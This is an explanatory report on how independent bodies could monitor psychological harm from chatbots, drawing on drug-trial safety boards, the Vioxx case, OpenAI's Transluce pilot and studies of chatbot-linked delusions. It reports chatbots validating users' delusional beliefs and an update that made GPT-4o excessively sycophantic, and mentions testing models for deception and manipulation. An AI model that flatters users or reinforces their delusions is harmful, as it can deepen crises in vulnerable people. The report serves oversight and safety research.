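In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let researchers from four outside organisations work inside the company for a limited time, under a programme it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers will study whether models behave as intended and how well the company's safeguards and monitoring work. They will not measure harm to users' mental health, but the programme's terms are a useful guide to what an AI company will agree to.

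One of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They will look at how well OpenAI's tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

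Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This lets OpenAI keep its secrets while readers can still see where that limited the work. A council on well-being could usefully adopt the same rule.

Transluce also controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to the committee.

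A similar route would have helped the council on well-being in January 2026. OpenAI didn't mention one when it announced the council, and the accounts of adult mode in The Decoder and The Next Web don't mention the committee. The committee may have discussed the feature privately. If it didn't, the directors who had the power to stop the launch may not have known how strongly the experts felt about the danger, and the experts couldn't stop it themselves.

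The pilot falls well short of what Altman promised. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic pledged to take in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman then made the same pledge for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organisations plan to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

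### Other companies

In December 2025, Anthropic described working with two specialist organisations that advise it on users in crisis: ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of crisis helplines, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The partnerships are meant to improve how Claude responds to people who mention suicide or self-harm and to direct them to a helpline in their own country.

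A person in crisis may be much better off with the right phone number. Sophie Rottenberg had the right number, but nobody knows whether she called it. A company that partners with a helpline would not know whether its users called either, unless the two found a lawful way to compare their records.

After families sued it over harm to teenagers, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its invented characters. It also said it would set up and fund an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab, to develop safety methods for AI entertainment. This research might make future products safer, but it is different from monitoring what happens to Character.AI's current users.

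Meta, then called Facebook, set up a safety advisory board of outside organisations in 2009, long before it had a chatbot, and has since consulted specialists on suicide and self-harm. Its Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on individual posts, was created for disputes about content. It is less clear who, if anyone, has a similar role for Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

### How the bodies compare with a safety board

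The table compares OpenAI's two standing bodies and the Transluce pilot with a typical safety board in a drug trial. "Not disclosed" means that OpenAI or Transluce has not made an arrangement public, though one may exist.

| | Trial safety board | OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Transluce pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | Usually the sponsor | OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve its staff |
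| Published charter | A written charter, not always public | Not disclosed | Main powers public, full terms not disclosed | Main terms public |
| Access to data on harm | Results by treatment group | Not disclosed | Company reports on released models; coverage of psychological harm not disclosed | Tests and transcripts, but no data on what happened to users |
| Independent analyst | Usually an outside statistician | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Transluce's own researchers |
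| Thresholds set in advance | Usually | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for psychological harm | Not disclosed |
| Company's duty to answer | No general duty, but some findings trigger an investigation and a report to FDA | Not disclosed; OpenAI keeps the decision | Must carry out the measures the committee requires | Not disclosed; Transluce can appeal to the committee |
| Right to publish or tell a regulator | Rarely on its own; FDA can request its records | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Can publish, with redactions |

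Transluce has a clearer right to publish than most trial boards do. Even if OpenAI promised to follow a well-being council's advice, the council would not become a safety board, because its members would still rely on whatever the company chose to show them.

The biggest gap is in data and analysis. Neither of OpenAI's standing bodies is known to have its own analyst for psychological harm, or any comparison of that harm between groups of users.

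OpenAI could fix part of the problem without a new law. It could publish the council's terms, let the council raise serious objections directly with the Safety and Security Committee, and promise a written answer within a month. It could also give the committee a small staff, including an epidemiologist who does not report to the people launching the product. The memorandum might help, because it already requires the business to provide staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission.

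The California Attorney General could press for this too. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must make senior people from the business available to the Attorney General's office every quarter, give the office timely information about the company's operations, and notify it before materially changing the committee's authority. These terms don't oblige the committee to report a psychological harm, but the office can ask about one at the next quarterly meeting.

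Even a well-staffed advisory council would struggle to interpret the figures that companies now produce. Suppose OpenAI told it that the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning had fallen from 0.15 percent to 0.12 percent after a new model came out. The model might be helping people, the detection software might have changed, or the most troubled users might have moved to another chatbot. The council could not tell which without knowing how the company had counted these users and what had happened to those who left.

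## Choosing, paying and protecting independent monitors

Good data would not help a monitor much if the company could pick friendly members, cut the monitor's budget or dismiss members for reporting unfavourable findings. A monitor's independence depends on who appoints and pays its members, who can remove them, what other income and investments they have, and who employs the people analysing the data.

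Since the sponsor of a drug trial usually appoints and pays the safety board, the safeguards deal mostly with the members' other interests.

### Conflict-of-interest rules for trial boards

A conflict of interest is an interest that could sway someone's judgement, whether or not it does. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance asks sponsors to check candidates for financial conflicts, such as an investment that the trial's result could substantially affect. It also advises against continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. A competitor might gain if the drug failed, so its consultants are no more suitable than the sponsor's.

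FDA also warns against intellectual conflicts. Someone known for strong views about a treatment may be unable to assess the data fairly and is usually a poor choice for the board.

The charter of a drug company's monitoring board should set out how members can be removed, how the board can be disbanded, and how FDA will learn the reasons. A company that followed this advice could not disband a board after a worrying meeting without FDA learning why. AI companies have no equivalent regulator, and OpenAI has not published the terms for removing members of its well-being council.

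FDA acknowledges that a very rigid definition of independence would exclude many of the researchers who know most about a disease, because they have usually worked with companies in the field. The statistician David DeMets, who had 30 years' experience of safety boards, made the same point in NPR's *Q&A* (2006). He considered working for the sponsor an obvious conflict and promoting its product on the speakers' circuit a possible one, but found research grants harder to judge.

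The board's analyst also needs some independence from the company. *The Role of SDAC in Health Model* (2019) describes how an outside statistical centre can serve the board in a company-funded trial. The centre's staff prepare the interim reports and draft the board's operating procedures and meeting notes. Whoever writes the notes decides how the board's doubts are recorded.

### The VIGOR board

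In 1999 Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis. The company was also running a trial called VIGOR, which it hoped would show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. The trial included about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. As it went on, the five members of its safety board saw that patients on Vioxx were having more heart problems than those on naproxen, and that the gap was widening.

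At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When the board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, Merck proposed counting only the heart problems reported by a date one month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed. This account comes from an NPR investigation, which the blog post *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006) quotes at length.

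When Merck published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, three of the 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx were left out because of the cut-off date. The naproxen group had four heart attacks, so readers saw a little over four times as many on Vioxx instead of five times as many. The journal's editors later published an expression of concern about the omission.

Thomas Schnitzer, who had run trials of Vioxx and similar drugs, told Pharm Exec that the board itself had chosen the date. Schnitzer was by then working on trials for a company that had a deal with Merck. His account may be close to NPR's, in which the chair agreed to the date.

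NPR also reported on the members' finances. Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. Soon after agreeing to the cut-off date, he signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board at $5,000 a day for 12 days over two years. By then the safety board had finished its formal meetings, but some patients were still taking their drugs. Another member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the board, then found that he had given presentations for its speakers' bureau in the summer of 1999.

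A Merck employee attended all the board's meetings, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. A lawyer for Merck said that this did not stifle discussion.

The sums come from NPR. Weinblatt did not dispute them in the replies quoted in *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest*, but wrote that he had always used his independent medical judgement and that the board had finished its work before he took the consulting work. The stockholding was probably too small to explain much by itself. Merck's shares fell about 27 percent on the day it withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and a similar fall would have cost the couple about $20,000.

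The board also had a scientific reason to hesitate. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the members could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Several experts told NPR that the board should have stopped the trial anyway, and one, Curt Furberg, said there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart. But these experts were judging with hindsight, and a board with no ties to Merck might have made the same decision.

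Nobody can now show whether the money influenced Weinblatt. That is a good reason to keep people with such ties off a board, because its members will often have to make close calls and ask others to trust them.

A later trial, which did have a placebo group, settled the question. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to Kravitz's *Author's Reply* (2006). NPR's *Documents Suggest Merck Tried to Censor Vioxx Critics* (2005) gives an estimate of at least 38,000 deaths from the drug in the United States, while *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, a journal article, gives about 10,000.

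FDA's current advice would rule out the stock and the speakers' bureau, and it would keep company staff out of the closed sessions, except perhaps a statistician presenting the data. It is less clear about the consulting contract, because FDA sets no waiting period before a former member can work for the sponsor. A chatbot monitor should have a waiting period, perhaps of two years, because a member who hopes to be hired later has a reason to please the company.

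### Who pays

An AI company could pay a monitor directly, as drug companies pay the boards that oversee their trials. This is quick and needs no new law. But a chatbot monitor, unlike a trial board, would have to keep going back for more money. The company could leave the budget unchanged while the number of users doubled, and the monitor would slowly fall behind without the company having to threaten anyone.

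A company can give money to a trust, whose trustees spend it on the monitor's work. This puts some distance between the company and the money. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example among technology companies. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on whether individual posts stay up, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

The board can only recommend changes to Meta's policies, though the company must reply within 60 days. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and that Meta implemented about 75 percent of them. That is a respectable share, but a reworded help page counts the same as an expensive redesign.

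This division of powers would work badly for a chatbot monitor. The Oversight Board can make binding rulings on individual posts but can only advise on policy. Psychological harm from a chatbot may come from how a model behaves across millions of conversations, and changing the model is closer to changing a policy than to ruling on a single post.

The trust also does not fully secure the board's funding. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Tolomia (2026). But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta then cut the funding significantly, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might pay nothing after that. In May 2026 the board announced that Meta had committed more money, reportedly $13 million, to keep it running through 2028.

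In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair Carozza writes that Meta's new money for the board will go into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back. But Meta can still decline to give more, and members who want the board to survive know this whenever they rule against the company, even if nobody at Meta mentions it.

A larger reserve would help. Suppose a monitor cost $20 million a year, and the company agreed to keep $100 million in the trust and top it up every January. If the company stopped paying after a critical report, the monitor could work for another five years and tell the public why its funds were running down. The company could still prolong disputes over which expenses were proper, so someone else would need to choose the trustees.

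An industry levy spreads the cost across all the companies. If the levy were based on user numbers, a company with 500 million users could fund a budget equal to the Oversight Board's original $30 million by paying six cents per user per year. Companies would also have to report their user numbers to the levy's collector, and the monitor could use those numbers to calculate rates of harm.

Great Britain made a similar change for gambling in April 2025, when a compulsory levy replaced the industry's voluntary donations for research and treatment. No single company can punish a body funded this way by withholding its share, but companies can lobby together for a lower rate or a narrower remit. American drug companies, whose fees pay for much of the FDA's work on new medicines, negotiate the terms with the agency every five years.

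A government could instead fund a public body from taxes. Its staff would not depend on the companies for their pay, and it could have legal powers that no company would grant voluntarily. Companies would then pressure the politicians who set its budget, or offer its best analysts several times their salary. A change of government could also weaken the body.

Public appointment doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. According to Scoop, the campaign group Public Citizen analysed 221 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory panels between 2001 and 2004. In 73 percent of the meetings, at least one panel member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Overall, 28 percent of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1 percent stepped aside.

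Without a new law, a well-funded trust is probably the best arrangement a company could set up. A levy would be better in the long run because it would also cover companies that would never volunteer.

### Experts with company ties

DeMets told NPR in 2006 that there were too few experienced people to give every drug trial a safety board. The shortage is probably worse for chatbots, because the field is new and the companies have already recruited many of its specialists. Others have research grants, and one 2026 study of user reports discloses unrelated funding from OpenAI. If a monitor applied FDA's rule about competitors, a psychologist with a continuing grant from Google could not help monitor ChatGPT.

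There is a reasonable case for accepting some of these people, because they know how the products work and what the company's figures leave out. A monitor made up entirely of outsiders could spend its first year learning what to ask for.

Ties to a company's opponents can also bring access. Krumholz, Hines and colleagues (2007) say in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* that they examined many of the court documents because they had taken part in the litigation at the request of people suing Merck. They learned things that a neutral researcher could not easily have found, but they would have been poor candidates for a neutral board. The same goes for a psychiatrist who is now paid to give evidence for or against OpenAI.

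A 2005 FDA panel vote illustrates the case against company ties. The panel supported allowing the painkiller Vioxx on the market by 17 votes to 15, and a similar drug, Bextra, by 17 to 13 with two abstentions, CBS News reported. *The New York Times* then found that ten of the 32 voters had ties to the drugs' makers. Without those ten, the panel would have rejected Vioxx by 14 to 8 and Bextra by 12 to 8.

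This does not prove that the ten voted for money. Companies tend to hire doctors who already think well of their drugs, so the opinion may have come before the payment. A lawyer for people suing over Vioxx suggested another motive, according to the Columbia Journalism Review: panel members may fear losing future research contracts if they vote "no". Public Citizen, however, found that excluding the members with conflicts of interest would not have changed the result of any vote it studied. Financial ties may therefore matter little in most decisions, but much of a monitor's important work would involve close ones.

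Some research groups work with companies but do not accept personal fees. Oxford University's Clinical Trial Service Unit was the regulatory sponsor of a large trial of a Merck cholesterol drug, and Merck had non-voting representatives on the steering committee. But the unit's staff do not accept speaking or consultancy fees, according to the REVEAL Collaborative Group's *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*. A chatbot monitor could similarly accept a member whose university had a grant from an AI company, as long as the member received no personal income from the company and the grant did not depend on the company's approval.

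A monitor would also need a rule on share ownership. Banning individual shares in AI companies but allowing broad funds would prevent most conflicts of interest from shareholdings. A total ban would leave hardly anybody to appoint, because almost anyone with a pension fund owns a little of Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Not every member has to be an expert on chatbots. A statistician who has spent 20 years comparing heart attack rates between groups of patients could learn to compare hospital admissions between groups of chatbot users, and is much less likely to have worked for an AI company. The monitor could make exceptions only for the few specialists it can't replace, and let them advise but not vote.

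### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

The AI Psychological Research Coalition, which held its first conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in October 2026, is a possible source of members. The coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes the conference as a meeting of psychologists and civil society leaders. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, and NPR reported that experts came from seven countries and the World Health Organization.

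One of the conveners, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, had surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one US state. More than half were already using chatbots, and in a typical classroom two to four said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. A monitor would benefit from including people who have run surveys like this, particularly as it is hard to tell from the companies' own figures why children choose a chatbot.

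However, the coalition is a campaign as well as a research network. It aims to address AI's psychological harms, and one of the conference's partners was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's Dalia Hashad told the meeting, "We are in a public health emergency." She may be right, but FDA's advice on intellectual conflicts would usually keep someone who had said this off a board deciding whether the harm was real.

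Excluding everyone who attended would be a mistake. People rarely study a harm for years without suspecting that it exists, and a monitor that excluded them all would have few members who could recognise it. The coalition could nominate candidates, and an appointing body could ask each of them what evidence would persuade them that a chatbot was safe. A researcher who had no answer would be a poor choice, as would a company's nominee who could not say what would count as harm.

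The appointing body should also be independent of the companies. The American Psychological Association is now OpenAI's partner on youth mental health, so it should probably not choose the people who monitor ChatGPT, though it would otherwise be an obvious candidate. The company being monitored could be allowed to object in writing to a nominee over a specific conflict of interest, without having a general veto.

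### Terms, lawsuits and resignations

Members need protection once they start work. With a single term of about four years, no member would have to please the company to be reappointed. Staggering the terms would prevent the company from replacing everyone at once and keep some members who remember the monitor's earlier requests. Only the appointing body should be able to remove a member, for reasons such as undisclosed income or persistent absence, and it should publish the reason.

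Pressure can also reach members through their employers. According to documents described by Prakash (2005), Merck watched doctors who questioned the safety of Vioxx, and it pressured their institutions. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* adds that Merck applied this pressure through deans and department chairs, often hinting that funding might disappear. A review commissioned by Merck's own board found that a marketing employee had made a list headed "36 Physicians to Neutralize", with notes such as "offer medical school grant". The reviewers found no evidence that senior managers had encouraged or condoned this, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx report clears Merck of ignoring risks*.

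AI companies also fund university research, so a monitor's rules should address the risk that a company will put pressure on a member through their university. The company could agree not to contact a member's employer about the monitor's work, and the university could promise in writing not to penalise the member for it. Neither promise would be easy to enforce, but a dean who had signed the university's promise might hesitate to pass on a company's complaint.

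A company might also sue a member of the monitor over a warning that drove away customers, and a bereaved family might sue because a warning came too late. A professor's university insurance may not cover outside work, and few psychiatrists would risk their own assets for a part-time post. The monitor should therefore have its own insurance, paid for in advance, that covers legal costs and damages unless a member has acted dishonestly. A company's promise to cover these costs would protect members much less, since the company might be the one suing.

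Members who resign should be free to explain why. A chatbot monitor might need to keep interim results secret, as trial boards do, while it compares two versions of a model, and it would always have to protect users' conversations. Neither kind of secrecy justifies stopping a former member from revealing that the company ignored a warning or refused to hand over data.

OpenAI's history suggests that members should get this freedom in writing before they join. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements. A monitor's contract should rule out such a clause and let a departing member publish a short statement, which the company may check for private data but not otherwise edit.

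## Defining psychological adverse events and collecting reports of them

Even an independent, securely funded monitor would have to decide what to count. Psychiatrists have no agreed criteria for "AI psychosis", so two hospitals that each report ten cases may be describing quite different patients. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, warn that people already use the label for mania without psychosis and for intense emotional dependence.

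They want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have lived through such episodes to agree on a working definition through a formal consensus process. Until then, a monitor could do without the label and record what happened to each person.

### What a report should contain

A useful report describes the event, how severe it was, when it happened in relation to chatbot use, and how likely it is that the chatbot contributed. A doctor can usually record all four for a rash that follows an antibiotic, but each is harder to record for a delusion.

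A delusion is harder to identify than a rash because someone has to find out how firmly a person holds a belief and whether evidence could change it. A user who writes that ChatGPT is conscious may be delusional, but may also be joking, writing a novel or stating a considered opinion. In a July 2026 YouGov poll cited by Au Yeung and colleagues, roughly 10 to 20 percent of US adults believed that AI systems were already conscious. A monitor that counted this belief as a delusion would have tens of millions of cases in the United States alone.

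A definition can also be too narrow. People in the reported cases mostly had delusions and seldom had the hallucinations or disordered speech that often accompany psychosis. A monitor that counted only cases with all of these symptoms would miss many people.

*Digital Adverse Events*, a proposal for a new category of harm, goes to the other extreme. It covers any unintended negative outcome, whether cognitive, emotional, behavioural or relational, that is "temporally associated" with using a digital system. Defining the event by timing rather than cause is sensible and matches medical practice. But someone briefly annoyed by a wrong answer would qualify, so a monitor would need to set a minimum severity.

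The type of an event doesn't determine its severity. A psychiatric admission, for example, can be a moderate or a serious harm depending on the circumstances, so Chung and colleagues graded severity separately in their review of news articles. The usual definition of a serious adverse event covers only medical outcomes, which suits drugs better than chatbots. That definition might exclude a man who spends his savings on a worthless invention and loses his job and his marriage, but never sees a doctor. A chatbot monitor should add a grade for ruinous social or financial harm, so that cases like his aren't grouped with minor ones such as a few nights of poor sleep.

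Patients who report a drug reaction often know which day they took the first tablet, but chatbot users can rarely say when a delusion began, and many had used the chatbot for months without harm. A report should give several dates: when the person started using the chatbot, when the use became heavy, when somebody first noticed a change, and when things were at their worst. If the odd beliefs came before the heavy use, the heavy use may be a symptom.

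Drug-safety staff commonly grade causation on a scale from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely". For the top grade, a reaction should fade when the patient stops taking the drug and ideally return when they take it again. But people who stop using a chatbot during a psychotic episode have often just gone into hospital, where they also start medication, sleep properly and have no access to recreational drugs. No responsible doctor would restore a patient's access to the chatbot to test whether the delusion returned.

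Most reports about chatbots would therefore be rated "possible", and some "probable". The case in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, in which the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several factors, would probably be rated "possible". Such reports are still worth keeping, because a hundred "possible" cases with the same unusual pattern would be a signal, even if nobody could be sure about any one of them.

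### Harm that builds up over weeks

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* explains why a monitor that counted bad chatbot replies instead of harmed people would miss much of the harm. Users in the reported cases drifted towards delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks, often through hundreds of exchanges. AI companies and researchers already test how chatbots respond to people in distress, but many of these tests score a single reply, and newer ones often run for only five turns.

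Longer tests find more problems. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation went on, while the October version was more consistent. Even these tests are short compared with heavy use, since a heavy user can get through 40 turns in an evening.

Even a very long test would miss some harms. For example, a woman might stay up later and later talking to a chatbot and start cancelling dinners with friends, even though the chatbot is always polite. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, make the same point about dependence and distorted beliefs, which can grow over months without any single dangerous reply or conversation.

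A chat log is also a poor guide to someone's mental state. A calm person and one close to a breakdown can type much the same words. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say least, and some whose speech is wild and disorganised may be no danger to anybody.

A monitor should therefore define an adverse event by what happened to the person. The *Journey* article, whose authors include psychiatrists in London and Aarhus, proposes that clinicians file short reports of suspected cases and invite patients to donate their chat logs. Researchers could then link the logs, with consent, to hospital admissions, changes in medication and episodes of self-harm. After a conversation, researchers would also ask volunteers how certain they felt of their beliefs, how strongly they wanted to continue, and how they slept that night.

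### The 185 accounts

Nobody has built that system yet, but the Human Line Project, the support group that shared members' chat logs with researchers, has also collected written accounts of harm through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the accounts the group received between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. The group removed identifying details before sending them to King's College London.

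The researchers started with 237 responses and discarded duplicates, inappropriate entries and those with too little detail, which left 185. Of these, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. The median age of those affected was 35. Over two-thirds of the responses came from North America, and 126 of the 185 named ChatGPT.

Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded the accounts. They marked each item, such as a delusion or a lost job, as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements. The main figures count only items marked as present.

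The raters found delusions in 102 accounts, or 55 percent. In 50 of these, the writer described the chatbot as validating the person's beliefs, but the raters worked only from the written accounts and not from the chats. The most common theme, in 47 of the 102, was that the AI was conscious. This may be partly because the form for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had thought the AI was conscious, alive or a real person.

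Four of the accounts from relatives and others described a death by suicide. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts and five described harm to other people. Social isolation appeared in 57 percent, relationship breakdown in 33 percent and job loss in 17 percent. Only eight accounts mentioned recovery, but the relatives' form had no question about it, so more people may have recovered.

The raters often disagreed about delusions. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. The raters gave the same answer on delusions for 70.8 percent of accounts, and kappa was 0.52. Those two figures imply that they would have agreed on about 39 percent by chance:

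(70.8 − 39) / (100 − 39) = 0.52

| Item | Accounts on which raters agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100% | 1.00 |
| Loss of sleep | 93.5% | 0.80 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 73.5% | 0.52 |
| First episode of a new mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |

These figures are from before the third rater was involved. The raters agreed well on deaths, admissions and lost sleep, but much less well on anything they had to interpret, so another team could have reached a number noticeably different from 102. Morrin and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to short accounts that did not always show how firmly someone held a belief. A monitor could reduce this disagreement by phoning the people who send in reports, which the researchers could not do because they had no contact details.

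Most of the 86 people whose accounts gave a date for the onset of harm were first harmed between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, excessively sycophantic. That month it also let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats. Either change may have contributed, but chatbot use was also growing, and the form opened in August, when people could easily recall the events of that spring and summer. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the update caused harm, but it is a good reason to look for a similar rise in hospital records.

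These figures do not measure prevalence, the share of chatbot users who are harmed. Dividing the 185 cases by ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users would give about one case per five million users, which is surely far too low because most harmed users have never heard of the Human Line Project. The 102 accounts also do not show that 55 percent of harmed users have delusions, because someone who has read about AI delusions in a newspaper is probably more likely to look for such a group than someone who has quietly stopped seeing friends.

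One author runs the Human Line Project, a support group. Two have research funding from OpenAI for other work, and one of these two was the rater who settled the disagreements. OpenAI had no role in the study, and the King's College researchers coded the accounts independently of the support group.

### The Danish psychiatric records

The Danish study of psychiatric patients avoided one of these problems because it did not rely on people volunteering their accounts. The researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for mentions of chatbots. Their search terms included likely misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and "chatboot", according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*.

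The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and resolved disagreements through discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have had harmful consequences for 38 of the patients. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Others had suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or mania that chatbot use might have made worse.

The 126 patients are mostly people whose chatbot use struck somebody as relevant, since a nurse has little reason to write down that a patient asked ChatGPT for a recipe. The figure of 38 in 126, or 30 percent, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots harm their users. Some of the notes described constructive uses, such as understanding symptoms or easing loneliness.

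The number of notes that mentioned possible harm rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, told Aarhus University that part of the rise was probably due to greater awareness among the staff writing the notes.

Staff could fix much of this by asking every new patient about chatbots, as they already ask about alcohol and drugs. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest taking a "technological history" that covers which chatbots the patient uses, for how long and how late at night, how attached the patient is to them, whether the chatbots have influenced important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops using them. If staff recorded the answers for everyone, the hospital would also know how many patients used chatbots without apparent harm. Researchers could then compare users with non-users, though the comparison would still leave out people who never see a psychiatrist.

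### How reporting works for medicines

Medicines regulators run schemes for reporting side effects. The United Kingdom started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the scheme, which now also covers medical devices. It relies on health professionals, patients and carers, according to MHRA's *Patient safety essay competition*. In the United States, the FDA keeps reports about medicines in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS).

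Patients in the United States and Britain can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Reporting is generally voluntary for patients and doctors but mandatory for drug companies. A company that learns of a serious and unexpected suspected reaction to its drug normally has 15 days to tell the FDA. British rules set the same limit for serious suspected reactions. If a patient phones the manufacturer to report liver failure, the regulator therefore receives a report too. AI companies have no reporting duty nearly as broad.

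Even so, regulators hear about only a small share of side effects. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies, published in *Drug Safety*, found that typically about 94 percent of adverse reactions went unreported, which would make the true total about 17 times the reported one. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent, so the multiple could be 6 or 50, and no one can tell which applies to a particular drug.

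People who gave evidence to a UK commission on AI in healthcare described similar problems with reporting AI failures, including under-reporting, inconsistent reports and staff who had never heard of the Yellow Card scheme, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

Researchers are not much better at reporting adverse events. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) cites a review of trials of products such as mental health apps. Only 26 percent of the trials reported adverse events in their main results, and they were inconsistent in reporting how serious the events were and whether the product caused them.

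Under-reporting would probably be worse for chatbots than for drugs. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows that the patient is taking it and has some idea which side effects to look for. Nobody prescribes ChatGPT, so a doctor may not know that a patient uses it or what harms to look for, and users who are still delusional are unlikely to report their own delusions.

### A Yellow Card for chatbots

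The Yellow Card scheme already has a reporting service for software and AI. In Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, the MHRA urges family doctors to report errors by the AI tools they use at work, such as programs that summarise appointments. Makers of software that counts as a medical device must also report serious incidents. The MHRA's examples of the dangers include a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions.

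People mostly confide in general-purpose chatbots. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), which announced a programme for testing how to regulate mental health AI, cited research suggesting that 37 percent of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or well-being. It noted that medical device rules may apply to some of these chatbots and not to others. If a patient breaks down after a month of using a licensed therapy app, the app's maker has a clear duty to report it, but the maker of a general assistant may have no such duty in the same situation.

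Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting Yellow Card to record psychological harms from AI, so that doctors would have a formal place to report them. The UK may be moving a little in that direction. HTN reports that the commission on AI in healthcare recommended improvements to the scheme in September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). But the commission was about healthcare, so the changes may do little for someone who talks to ChatGPT alone at home.

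A chatbot scheme would need a different reporting form. Patients can copy the name and batch number of a medicine from the box, but most chatbot users don't know which version of a model answered them. Companies could add a button that creates a report and fills in the model version, the date and whether memory was switched on. Users would still need a way to report without the button, since some would not trust the company to pass on a complaint about itself.

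Relatives should have their own reporting form. In the Human Line Project's accounts, relatives and others were 38 percentage points more likely than users to describe a loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that anything was wrong. Without relatives' reports, a scheme would also record no deaths.

### Comparing reports between products

Once a scheme has reports about several chatbots, its staff can check whether one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about any one product. Drug regulators have long done this with the proportional reporting ratio. The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people use each product, so it is useful when companies do not disclose those numbers.

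Suppose a scheme has received 300 reports, of which 100 are about product A. The figures are invented.

| | Delusions | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | a = 40 | b = 60 | 100 |
| All other products | c = 30 | d = 170 | 200 |

The ratio divides the share of product A's reports that concern delusions by the same share for all the other products:

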